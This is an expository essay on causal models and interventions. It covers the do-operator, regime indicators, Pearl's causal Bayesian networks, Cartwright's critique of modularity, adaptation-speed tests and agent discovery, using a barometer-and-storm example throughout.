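Learned mechanisms raise a harder problem, because an intervention can produce inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose the barometer always fell when the pressure was low and never otherwise, and a network learned to predict storms from both the pressure and the barometer. Pushing the needle down on a high-pressure day would give the network a combination that was absent from its training data. If the model were a table of frequencies, the entry for that combination would be zero divided by zero, and the altered model would be undefined. A neural network would output some storm probability q, so the altered model would still be a probability distribution, but its overall storm probability would be 0.24 + 0.7q, which can lie anywhere between 0.24 and 0.94. The correct value of q is 0.1, but every other value fits the training data equally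 well.

More observational data of the same kind would not help. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment is an ancestor of the outcome, and some of the treatment's values might have probability zero, then the graph and the observational distribution do not determine its effect. In a case like this one, where the pressure affects the barometer and, according to the network, the storm, they would determine the effect if every reading had positive probability at every pressure.

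Some models, such as undirected ones, have no separate mechanism for each variable. An undirected model multiplies factors that measure how well values go together, without treating any variable as the parent of another. The barometer distribution has the form f(L, B) × g(L, S), which can be divided between f and g in many ways. We could put the probability of low pressure into f, so that f = P(L) × P(B | L) and g = P(S | L), or we could put it into g, and the joint distribution would be the same. Suppose we try to imitate an intervention on the barometer by deleting f and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. If g contains P(L), the storm probability is 0.31. If f contained it, low pressure now has probability 0.5, and the storm probability is 0.45. Keeping f and fixing the barometer's value gives 0.656 in both cases, but this is conditioning, not intervention. The do-operator has no definite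 meaning here until we specify which part of the product belongs to the barometer.

### Interventions as ordinary probability

Forré and Mooij's intervention nodes suggest that one could do without a special operator and make the intervention a variable like any other. Dawid has developed this idea into a general approach to causal questions. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses a regime indicator, a variable that records whether the system is running undisturbed or someone has set a particular value. For the barometer, it has three values:

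| Regime | Probability of a fall if pressure is low | Probability of a fall if not |
|---|---|---|
| Idle: nobody intervenes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Someone forces the needle down | 1 | 1 |
| Someone holds the needle up | 0 | 0 |

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) explains that the regime indicator is logically a parameter. It selects which distribution applies, without requiring a probability for the intervention.

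In this approach, a causal claim is a statement that some probability is the same in every regime. Given the pressure, the storm is independent of the barometer's regime, because its probability is 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the pressure, whether or not anyone touches the needle. Given only the barometer reading, the storm depends on the regime, because the probability of a storm when the needle falls is 0.656 in the idle regime and 0.31 when someone has forced the needle. Dawid calls a DAG that includes regime indicators an augmented DAG, and holds that all of its causal content lies in the independences it implies.

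Dawid shows that Pearl's causal graphs have the same meaning as augmented DAGs in which every variable has a regime indicator, and credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993. Dawid objects that Pearl usually omits these variables, which makes a causal graph look the same as a graph of observed independences even though its claims are much stronger. Dawid states the assumptions that lead from the observed independences to the augmented graph.

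*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) identifies a gap in Dawid's derivation of the augmented graph. Some steps are valid only if the set of possible regime combinations meets a certain condition. The condition holds if people can decide freely, for each variable, whether to intervene and what value to set. It might not hold if, for example, a doctor's first treatment decision limits the options for the second. Dawid's conclusion can still hold under some such restrictions, but not all.

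Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that causal inference needs no special notation. They write two copies of each variable, one for the observed setting and one for the intervention setting, and specify a single joint distribution over both. In their main example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so a survey would show longer headaches at higher doses even if aspirin did nothing. They assume that the distribution of severity is the same in both settings, and so is the way severity and dose determine duration. They also assume that the dose does not depend on severity in the intervention setting. Ordinary probability theory then gives an expected duration proportional to 1/tᶜ for an assigned dose t, where c measures aspirin's strength, so a higher dose shortens the headache whenever c is positive.

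They conclude that the do-operator is "syntactic sugar", a programmer's term for convenient notation that could be replaced by a longer expression. Pearl, by contrast, has written that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator". They attribute most of the disagreement to the word "statistical", which they say Pearl's side uses only for associations among observed variables.

They are right about the notation, but their method requires the same causal knowledge as Pearl's. Someone still has to decide which distributions the two settings share, and they acknowledge that data from the observed setting alone cannot settle this. Their approach does change where one might look for a causal model in an agent. A world model needs no component that deletes arrows or replaces tables. A network with an input for the regime could meet the stability condition if its output for each hard intervention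 factorised over the cut graph and kept the other variables' mechanisms the same. A network trained only to reproduce passive recordings, with no such input, supplies just one distribution, so the stability condition does not apply until someone adds a rule for altering that distribution.

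## What the two conditions show together, and what they leave open

De los Riscos and colleagues state the two conditions together in an April 2026 working paper on schema-based learning, which builds agents out of small reusable units of knowledge called schemas. A perceptual schema, for example, turns sensor readings into observations. A predictive schema takes the agent's observations, its decisions and its assumptions about hidden variables, and returns probabilities for something else, such as a storm.

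Mathematically, a predictive schema is a probability kernel: for each input, it gives a probability distribution over the outputs. A neural network, a set of symbolic rules or a probabilistic program could all compute the same kernel. The paper calls a predictive schema causal if its kernel meets two conditions:

- **C1.** For some DAG over the schema's variables, the factorisation condition holds for the outputs given the inputs, with one factor per output variable.
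- **C2.** The stability condition holds when someone fixes any of the variables, and the framework still accepts the resulting kernel.

The factorisation has no factors for the schema's inputs. For example, a schema that takes the pressure (L) and predicts the barometer reading (B) and the storm (S) needs only P(B | L) and P(S | L), and does not have to represent how common low pressure is. C1 requires that the agent's prediction break up into separate steps, and C2 requires that the agent can still make a prediction when any of these steps is overridden.

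### Whether C2 adds anything to C1

As the previous section proved, in a finite acyclic model with complete tables, replacing mechanisms always gives a valid distribution that factorises over the cut graph. C2 therefore depends only on whether the framework accepts the new kernel. If the accepted class contains the model's mechanisms and all fixed values, and is closed under combination, then C2 follows from C1.

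The paper defines the accepted kernels as a "full subcategory" of all probability kernels. A category here consists of spaces of possible values and the kernels between them. A full subcategory may omit some of the spaces, but it keeps every kernel between those that remain. Fixing a variable changes the kernel but not its input or output space, so the framework accepts the result. Under this definition, C2 excludes nothing that C1 allows.

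The paper also describes each accepted kernel as the interpretation of some schema, which suggests a narrower class. C2 would then exclude some cases, possibly including the barometer software that accepts only positive variances. The paper calls its framework unfinished, and its proofs assume that the class is closed in the ways they need. In *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023), closure is part of the definition, because an intervention on a "causal space" is a new causal space.

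C1 is also weak on its own, because a complete DAG fits any distribution. If we can choose the graph freely, every distribution over finitely many variables meets both conditions. The barometer distribution meets them with six complete graphs, one for each order of the three variables. The probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down is 0.656 in the two graphs that put the barometer first and 0.31 in the other four. De los Riscos and colleagues do require the DAG to match the dependencies declared in the schema's specification, but a designer or a learning procedure has to supply that specification, and it may be wrong.

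### Models that pass and disagree

All three Markov equivalent graphs for the barometer meet both conditions, so meeting them doesn't establish that a graph is the true one. The first column below is for the true graph.

| Probability | barometer ← pressure → storm | barometer → pressure → storm | storm → pressure → barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, after seeing the barometer fall | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
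| Storm, after forcing the needle down | 0.31 | 0.656 | 0.31 |
| Storm, after lowering the pressure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Barometer falls, after lowering the pressure | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

Some experiments would not correct an agent with the middle model. If it lowered the pressure, it would see storms 80% of the time, as it expected.

A model can also meet both conditions while leaving out a variable. Suppose an agent has no concept of air pressure, and its model has a single arrow from the barometer to the storm. In this model, the barometer falls with probability 0.34, and the probability of a storm is 0.656 if it falls and 0.132 otherwise. The model fits the records of both variables and meets C1 and C2, but it too gives a storm probability of 0.656 when someone forces the needle down.

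Drawing the arrow from the storm to the barometer would give the correct probability of a storm, 0.31, when someone forces the barometer down. But that model also implies that if someone produced a storm artificially, the barometer would fall with probability 0.72, when the true figure is 0.34. A model with no arrow would be right about both interventions, but it would give a storm probability of only 0.31 after an ordinary fall in the barometer. No DAG over these two variables can correctly predict both observations and interventions, because their common cause is missing.

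A model that satisfies C1 and C2 therefore has the form of a causal model, but it may not be correct. De los Riscos and colleagues, for example, learn a graph by adding arrows for as long as this improves a score, then deleting or reversing arrows in the same way. They argue that this procedure ends with a graph in the same equivalence class as the true one. Given the weather records, it could return any of the three graphs in the table, and all three would count as causal under the paper's definition.

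(Their rule for reversing an arrow X → Y also needs a correction. It requires every other parent of Y to be a parent of X, but the converse must hold too. Otherwise one could reverse the last arrow of barometer → pressure → storm, which would create a collider and leave the equivalence class.)

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that intervention is a purely mathematical operation that can be applied to any Bayesian network. The network's arrows correspond to causes in the ordinary sense if the results of an intervention match what would happen in the real system.

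### Pearl's definition

Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network includes that comparison. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, start with a collection of distributions, one for each way of setting some of the variables and leaving the others alone. They assume only that a variable set to x has the value x with probability 1. A DAG is a causal Bayesian network for this collection if the truncated factorisation gives every distribution in it.

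In the barometer example, each of the three variables can be left alone, set to "yes" or set to "no", so the collection has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 distributions. The true graph reproduces all of them from its five numbers. The graph barometer → pressure → storm reproduces the observational distribution, but it gives 0.656 for a probability that is 0.31 in the collection. It is therefore not a causal Bayesian network for the weather.

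The mistaken agent's graph does meet the definition for a different collection, the 27 distributions that the agent itself would predict. The definition therefore tests whether the graph is correct when the collection comes from real experiments, and whether an agent's answers to questions about interventions are consistent with each other when the collection comes from those answers.

### Equivalent local tests

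It is difficult to check a whole product of mechanisms at once while still building a graph. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl therefore prove that Pearl's definition is equivalent to three others, which concern smaller parts of the graph, and offer these as criteria for "coherence testing" and for constructing networks. The last column shows how the graph barometer → pressure → storm fails each criterion when we compare it with the real weather.

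| Version | Main requirement | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | A variable's probabilities given its parents stay the same when someone sets other variables. | When the barometer falls, the pressure is low with probability 0.794 normally, but 0.3 if someone forced the needle. |
| Missing-link | If no arrow runs from X to Y, setting X makes no difference to Y once someone has set Y's parents. | The barometer has no parents in this graph, but lowering the pressure raises its probability of falling from 0.34 to 0.9. |
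| Pairwise | If no arrow runs from X to Y, changing X makes no difference to Y while someone holds all the other variables fixed. | With the storm held fixed, changing the pressure still moves the barometer. |

All three versions also require every distribution in the collection to satisfy the Markov condition for the graph. The missing-link and pairwise versions also require that setting a variable's parents has the same effect on it as observing them. The pairwise version further requires that if neither of two variables has a direct effect on a third, the two together have no direct effect on it.

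The modular version implies Pearl's. By the Markov condition, each distribution in the collection is a product with one factor per variable. The factor for each variable set by intervention is 1, and by modularity, every other factor equals its observational counterpart. The product is therefore the truncated factorisation.

The local versions are useful because people often know about particular mechanisms. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl give the example of fire and smoke. Both fire → smoke and smoke → fire can represent any joint distribution of the two, but anyone who imagines blowing smoke into a room will reject smoke → fire, because they know something about fires that the joint distribution does not contain.

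They argue that the pairwise version is the easiest to test because it compares two variables at a time, while modularity requires checking each variable against every set of outside interventions. A complete check is still long, however, because the Markov condition and the comparison between setting and observing apply to interventions on every set of variables.

### Deriving the graph from interventions

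So far, someone has had to propose a graph before testing it. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (Sadeghi and Soo, 2023) instead derives the graph from the interventional distributions. This takes only one distribution per variable, from an experiment that randomly resets that variable. X is a cause of Y if the two are dependent in the experiment that resets X. It is a direct cause if, roughly, the two remain dependent once we take Y's other causes into account. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

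For the weather, this takes three experiments. Resetting the pressure changes how often the barometer falls and how often storms come, while resetting the barometer or the storm changes nothing else. These results give the true graph. If nobody had recorded the pressure, we would find that neither the barometer nor the storm causes the other, but that the two are still correlated in the passive records. No DAG over these two variables alone could describe that situation. Sadeghi and Soo mark such cases with a two-headed arrow, which indicates a hidden common cause.

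Their central axiom is that causation is transitive, so if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. They use this axiom and two technical conditions on independence to prove that each experiment's distribution satisfies the Markov condition for the graph without the arrows into the reset variable. When that graph is a DAG, this is the factorisation C2 requires. Further axioms connect the experiments to the observational distribution.

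Some ordinary causal models violate the transitivity axiom. Suppose a switch affects how many times a machine tosses a coin, the machine prints a list of the results, and someone copies down the first result. The switch affects the list and the list determines the copy, but the switch does not affect the copy. The graph switch → list → copy, with its mechanisms, still meets C1 and C2.

Sadeghi and Soo warn against confusing their axioms with a model that gives the "correct" causal relationships. If we asked the agent that believes barometer → pressure → storm to predict the three experiments, its answers would satisfy the axioms, and the construction would return its mistaken graph. The method could therefore reveal what an agent believes about causes, but someone would have to run the experiments to check whether those beliefs were right.

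### What observation cannot settle

An agent that has only observed has just one of the 27 distributions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this is not enough to determine the rest. They consider models with deterministic mechanisms and a random background state. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that two such models that agree on everything at one of Pearl's three levels almost never have to agree at the next. For a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a lower level determines everything at a higher one is zero.

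For the step from observation to intervention, they have a stronger result, which holds without exception. Every model has a rival with the same observational distribution and different interventional ones. If some of the variables are dependent, the rival can be a model in which a single hidden variable sets all the others. In the barometer example, the hidden variable would set pressure, barometer and storm together each day, giving each of their eight combinations its usual probability. The records would look the same, but because none of the three would affect another, lowering the pressure would leave the probability of a storm at 0.31 instead of raising it to 0.8.

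Finding no correlation doesn't settle the matter either. In one of their examples, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent. The treatment might do nothing. Alternatively, there might be four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the treatment by choice? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
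| No | No | Yes |

The survey would look the same in both cases. But in the second, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the patients in the last row would benefit from the treatment but never choose it.

The theorem shows that observational data alone cannot answer every interventional question. It does not rule out causal inference from observational data combined with assumptions, such as a partly known graph or faithfulness. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues stress that many of the field's best-known results rely on this combination.

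Even without a graph, the records limit the possible answers. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl note that in any causal Bayesian network, the probability of y after setting X to x is at least the observational probability of x and y together. The barometer falls and a storm comes on 22.3% of days, and forcing the needle down on those days would change nothing. The records contain no information about what forcing the needle would do on the 66% of days when it would not have fallen by itself, so the probability of a storm after forcing it down could be anywhere from 0.223 to 0.883. An agent that accepted these records but answered 0.1 would be incoherent, whatever graph it used, while 0.31 and 0.656 are both coherent.

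Correct answers about every intervention would still leave most counterfactual questions open. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. C1 and C2 do not distinguish these cases, because the interventional distributions are the same in both cases.

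### Causal world models and identifiability

Kori and Russo define a causal world model around an agent's own actions. Their example is a robot that sees images of a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. Its model first infers the objects and the relations between them, such as one block leaning on the other. It then predicts how an action will change these objects and relations, and generates the next image. The definition also includes a utility function, which neither condition includes.

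Kori and Russo then ask which parts of such a model the data can determine. A class of models is strongly identifiable if any two that give the same observable distribution must be identical. Kori and Russo consider this too strict for most purposes. Two models could make the same predictions and lead to the same actions even if one stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and the other does the reverse. They therefore also define identifiability up to an equivalence, which lets models with the same observable distribution differ only in ways that preserve what matters for the task.

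Whether a difference matters depends on the component. Swapping the slots does no harm if the rest of the model changes to match. For the causal graph, Kori and Russo say that observations can identify it up to Markov equivalence, and note that equivalent graphs can imply different effects for the same action. Even identifying the graph to that extent requires them to assume that the model contains or can infer every relevant common cause. The barometer → storm model violates that assumption, and checking C1 and C2 would not reveal the violation.

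C2 concerns setting any variable, while a causal world model in Kori and Russo's sense only has to predict the effects of actions the agent can take. For example, a robot might be able to push the barometer needle but not alter the air pressure. By pushing at random times and recording the weather, it could learn that forcing the needle leaves the probability of a storm at 0.31, which would rule out barometer → pressure → storm. It still couldn't distinguish the true graph from storm → pressure → barometer, because both give the same predictions for every push of the needle. The two graphs give different predictions about whether lowering the pressure would bring a storm.

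## Why the other mechanisms should stay unchanged

The do-operator replaces one factor of the product and keeps the others by definition. Nothing guarantees that the world behaves the same way. If pushing down a barometer's needle somehow changed how often low pressure brings storms, the model would still give a storm probability of 0.31, and it would be wrong. Philosophers call the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay as they were modularity. The usual case for it has two premises and a conclusion:

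- Each variable has its own mechanism, distinct from the mechanisms of the other variables.
- It is possible to change one mechanism without changing another.
- Therefore, after a change to one mechanism alone, every other factor in the product is the same as before.

The conclusion applies only to actions that really do change a single mechanism, and it takes further work to tell which actions those are.

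The economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this problem in the 1940s under the name of autonomy. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. One can measure precisely how its top speed depends on the throttle, but the relation may fail as soon as any part of the engine changes. A relation is autonomous if it still holds when other parts of the system change. In the barometer example, the 0.8 probability of a storm given low pressure is autonomous. The probability given a falling barometer is not, because it dropped from 0.656 to 0.604 when rust made the needle stick, although nothing about the weather had changed.

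### From manipulation to the Markov condition

Modularity concerns what happens when someone intervenes on a system, while the causal Markov condition concerns which variables are independent without intervention. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that the two are connected. They hold that the Markov condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, and that nobody can reject the condition and keep that view.

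On low-pressure days the barometer's needle falls 90% of the time. Suppose the remaining variation comes from causes that affect only the barometer, such as dust in a hinge. At a given pressure, these causes move the needle much as a finger would. Since the barometer has no effect on storms, moving the needle this way should not make storms more or less frequent. The barometer and the storm are therefore independent given the pressure, as the Markov condition requires.

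This requires that the barometer have causes of its own and that those causes be unrelated to whatever else influences the storm. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that either is true in general. Her objections appear in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009), a commentary on Hausman and Woodward that was first published in 2002.

### The toaster and the sealed device

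Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is that another system is possible with the same causal laws, except that one effect has a fixed value. The do-operator describes this kind of change. The second is that each effect in the existing system has a cause of its own, which can move that effect through its whole range without disturbing anything else. Cartwright argues against the claim that every causal system is modular in the second sense.

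She uses a toaster as her main example against the premise that one mechanism can change without another. A sensor expands in the heat and closes a circuit, which pulls back a catch and releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so the rack moves exactly as the lever does, and it seems that nothing could move the rack alone.

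Hausman answers that the usual list of causes is incomplete. The lever moves the rack only when the bolt is in place, and the bolt has nothing to do with the circuit, so it could serve as the rack's own cause. Cartwright objects that the bolt is part of what makes the device this kind of toaster, not one of the causes operating inside it. She also doubts that it could serve as the rack's own cause, because it never varies in toasters that match the design. Factories do sometimes leave the bolt out, but a careless factory may make other mistakes in the same toasters.

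These replies work well against the claim that the rack has a cause of its own, but they are weaker against the do-operator. Someone with a spanner can remove the bolt and hold the rack in place, and the lever will still break the circuit. Cartwright sets this version of modularity aside, saying only that she sees no grounds for assuming that the right alternative system is always possible.

Another of her examples challenges it more strongly. Imagine a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a cover that nobody can penetrate without affecting every part at once. If causation required modularity, either such a device could not exist or its parts would not act on one another, however much they seemed to. Both are hard to believe. An agent's model of the device could still meet both formal conditions, but its predictions about changing a single part would describe an experiment that nobody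 could run.

Defenders of modularity also argue that people want causal knowledge so they can predict the results of their actions, which seems to require a way of changing a cause without also influencing the effect by another route. Cartwright points out that medicine manages without one. Taking a tablet puts the drug in the body, but it also makes the patient feel cared for, which may help recovery. Researchers give the control group a dummy tablet and compare the results, rather than looking for a delivery method without this side effect. If 60% recover with the drug and 45% with the dummy, the drug itself adds 15 percentage points, provided that the two influences add up. The researchers need to know how large the side effect is, but it doesn't have to be zero.

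### The factory and its by-product

Cartwright's best-known example is a chemical factory. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, put numbers on it. When the factory runs, it succeeds in making its product 80% of the time. Whenever it succeeds it also makes a pollutant, and it never makes one without the other. The two end up in separate tanks, and neither causes the other. The graph is therefore product ← factory → pollutant, which has the same shape as the barometer's, but multiplying the mechanisms gives the wrong answer:

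| When the factory runs | Actual probability | Product of separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Product and pollutant | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Product only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.04 |

This challenges the premise that each variable has its own mechanism, because a single chance process determines both outcomes. Adding an arrow from the product to the pollutant would correct the joint probabilities, but the model would then imply that emptying the product's tank gets rid of the pollutant, when in fact it would still be there 80% of the time. No DAG over these three variables correctly represents both observations and interventions.

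The example also shows why it is hard to derive the Markov condition from modularity. Either tank's contents can be changed without affecting the other's, yet the two are dependent given the factory. Emptying a tank breaks the connection that made its contents informative about the other's, so it reveals little about how the two vary together without intervention.

One response is to add a missing variable, R, for whether the reaction takes place, which has probability 0.8 when the factory runs. R determines whether the product and the pollutant appear, so they are independent given R, and the graph factory → R → both tanks satisfies the Markov condition. For a real factory this is surely the right repair. But Cartwright stipulates that her factory has no such intermediate step, and Clark Glymour has objected that no such factory exists.

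Gebharter and Retzlaff take the possibility seriously and offer cases that are harder to dismiss. When a particle decays into two, the fragments fly off in opposite directions, so finding one in a region makes it almost certain that the other is in the opposite region. With pairs of entangled photons, explaining the correlation by a hidden state that settles both measurements in advance conflicts with Bell's theorem under widely accepted assumptions. Some philosophers respond by weakening the Markov condition. Gebharter and Retzlaff prefer to keep it and add a separate element to the model for non-causal dependences, such as the rule that the fragments must go opposite ways.

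Hausman and Woodward returned to the argument twice in 2004. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, they accept that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps, reconstruct their central argument, and question whether the Markov condition typically fails when causes work by chance. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they argue that a violation of the condition would go against the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously, and would break the expected connection between the independences people find with and without interventions.

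That expectation is an additional premise, though a reasonable one, and it explains why almost everyone who hears about the factory starts looking for R. Someone who believes a single chance event can produce two effects at once has already rejected that premise, and facts about manipulation alone will not change their mind.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

In machine learning, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues turned modularity into a general principle about data, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) states that changing one mechanism does not change any other, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about any other. In its example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but temperature depends on altitude through the same physical law everywhere.

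The condition that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another goes beyond modularity. If the same careless mechanic built two machines, an engineer could repair either without touching the other, but a fault in one would still be a reason to suspect a fault in the other.

A related assumption is that changes are sparse, meaning that when the data shift, only one or a few mechanisms have changed. If so, the right graph should need fewer corrections than a wrong one. Suppose that in a stormier season the pressure is low on 60% of days instead of 30%:

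| Graph | Number in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressure → barometer | Pressure is low | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | Barometer falls, if pressure is low | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Barometer falls, if not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| barometer → pressure | Barometer falls | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| | Pressure is low, if barometer falls | 0.794 | 0.931 |
| | Pressure is low, if not | 0.045 | 0.143 |

The two graphs are Markov equivalent and fit each season equally well, but the true graph needs one new number and the reversed graph needs three.

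### Adaptation speed as a test

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) based a test on this difference. They used two variables, A and B, each with ten possible values, where A causes B. They trained one model with the arrow A → B and another with the arrow B → A until both fitted the data equally well. Then they changed the distribution of A at random, kept the mechanism of B the same, and trained both models on new examples one at a time.

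Over 10,000 runs, the correct model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models ended up equally good. Bengio and colleagues explain this by counting the parameters each model has to relearn. The correct model has to relearn only the 9 parameters for the distribution of A, while the reversed model has to relearn all 99 of its parameters.

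A program then used adaptation speed to learn the direction of the arrow, starting with a probability of 0.5 for each direction. After each short episode of adaptation, it raised the probability of the model that had predicted the new examples better during that episode. It did this without any information about what had changed. The probability of A → B reached nearly 1 within 500 episodes, whether each variable had ten possible values or a hundred.

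In these experiments the change always affected the cause. Bengio and colleagues noted that the advantage would have been smaller if B's mechanism had changed instead. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues found in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) that the advantage can vanish or even reverse. They also found that the parameter count does not fully explain it, because the standard guarantees for this kind of learning typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not how many there are. They therefore compared the squared distances between each model's old and new parameters, measured on a logarithmic scale.

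If the cause changes and each variable has K values, this distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the true one. In the stormier season above, it is about 2.6 times as large. If someone instead randomises the effect, so that it no longer depends on the cause, which model has the shorter distance depends on the effect's new distribution. Suppose a machine makes the barometer's needle fall on a fixed share of days, regardless of the pressure. By the same measure, the true graph has the shorter distance only if that share is between about 43% and 83%. If the needle falls on 90% of days, the reversed graph has the shorter distance.

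Their simulations, which used 20 values per variable, supported this. With one common way of generating the distributions, the reversed model was faster after changes to the effect. The correct model was faster by a larger margin after changes to the cause, so it was still faster on average over an equal mix of the two kinds of change. With a more symmetric way of generating the distributions, the correct model was only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect.

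*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the comparison to include a third variable that biases the other two. The reversed model again adapts faster when the effect changes enough. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) directly measures how much each conditional probability changes, instead of using adaptation speed. This method is simpler, but it still relies on the mechanism of the effect staying the same.

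Modularity held in all of Le Priol and colleagues' simulations, since each change replaced one mechanism and left the other intact. Even so, faster learning did not reliably follow from having fewer changed mechanisms. Quick adaptation is therefore good evidence for a graph only when there is reason to think the changes mostly affected causes.

Whether a change is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. If a learner sees only mixtures of A and B, as a camera's pixels mix the objects in a scene, a change to A alone alters everything it sees. Bengio and colleagues showed, in a very simple case with one adjustable angle, that a program could learn to undo the mixing by looking for the variables that made adaptation fastest. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that everyday life is sparse when described in suitable terms. For example, a shattering vase involves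 countless molecules, but we can explain it by saying that a cat knocked it off the shelf.

### Mechanisms that respond to one another

A cat raises a different problem because it may behave differently if someone moves the shelf. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so the mouse learns to go right.

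Now suppose someone swaps the probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left. This directly alters only the mechanism that determines whether a given position has cheese. An observer who assumed the mouse's mechanism stayed the same would predict that it goes right and finds cheese 30% of the time, but once the mouse has learned about the change, it goes left and finds cheese 70% of the time. Although each variable has its own mechanism, the mouse's mechanism changes too unless an experimenter holds its choice fixed by force.

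Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if its heater cooled the room instead, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do so. Under this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. The same is true of a program trained by trial and error whose policy no longer changes after training.

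To represent systems in which some mechanisms respond to changes in others, "Discovering Agents" adds a variable for every mechanism. In the mouse's graph, the original arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The new variables stand for the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese, and arrows run from the ice and cheese variables to the decision rule. This restores modularity among the mechanisms. Moving the cheese changes the decision rule, but not how the rule depends on the ice and the cheese's location. The mouse still picks the direction more likely to lead to food.

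An experimenter can find these arrows by varying one mechanism, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether the mouse's rule changes. Further experiments show why it changes. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the location of the cheese, so its response depends on the consequences of choosing. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop caring about the ice, which shows that position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

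Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under fairly strong assumptions. Agents must always choose optimally, break ties in a consistent way, and be able to learn about each change the experimenter makes. The procedure can also go wrong when two agents share a goal. If a robot and the person it is helping want the same outcome, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

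Mechanisms outside an agent's own policy can also respond. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks a user model predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if designers fit the user model to past data, a change in how people react to content will change the model's predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. The graph with mechanism variables has an arrow for this influence, which the original graph lacks. When two agents adapt to each other, the arrows between their decision rules form a cycle, which the framework permits among mechanisms but not among ordinary variables.

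Whether an observer needs the extra variables depends on how long a change lasts. If someone moves the cheese to the left for a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule and without the mouse noticing, the mouse goes right as usual and the ordinary do-operator gives the correct prediction. If the cheese stays on the left from then on, the mouse has time to learn, and a prediction that keeps the mouse's old mechanism will fail.

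## Which actions count as interventions

A causal model does not identify which real actions change only one mechanism. The operation do(B = falls) rewrites a probability table in the model. To test a prediction about this operation, someone must first decide which real actions carry it out, for example whether pushing a needle with a finger does. Researchers often leave this decision unstated. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the most natural way of making it leaves such predictions untestable.

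They begin with an imagined conversation in which Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. He knows that no hidden factor affects both, but not which one causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5, which should leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that changes both quantities without fixing B, and she asks him to try again. His next attempt makes B equal to 5 but also fixes A at 1, and Sofia says that he has intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia says that she was right.

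She would not have accepted any other result. She now predicts that if you fix B at 5 without changing the distribution of A, B will be 5 and the distribution of A will not have changed, which is true whichever way the arrow points.

### Linking actions to interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues use four definitions to separate the parts of this dispute. A data-generating process is a set of actions, including leaving the system alone, together with the probability distribution each action produces over raw measurements, such as the pixels of a photograph. The definition doesn't assume that these distributions come from a causal graph. A representation is a set of variables computed from the measurements, such as whether the barometer reading in the photograph has fallen.

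An interpretation is a rule that assigns to each action the interventions in the model that the action carries out. An action may carry out none of them, or several. A model that fits the observational distribution is interventionally valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for that intervention.

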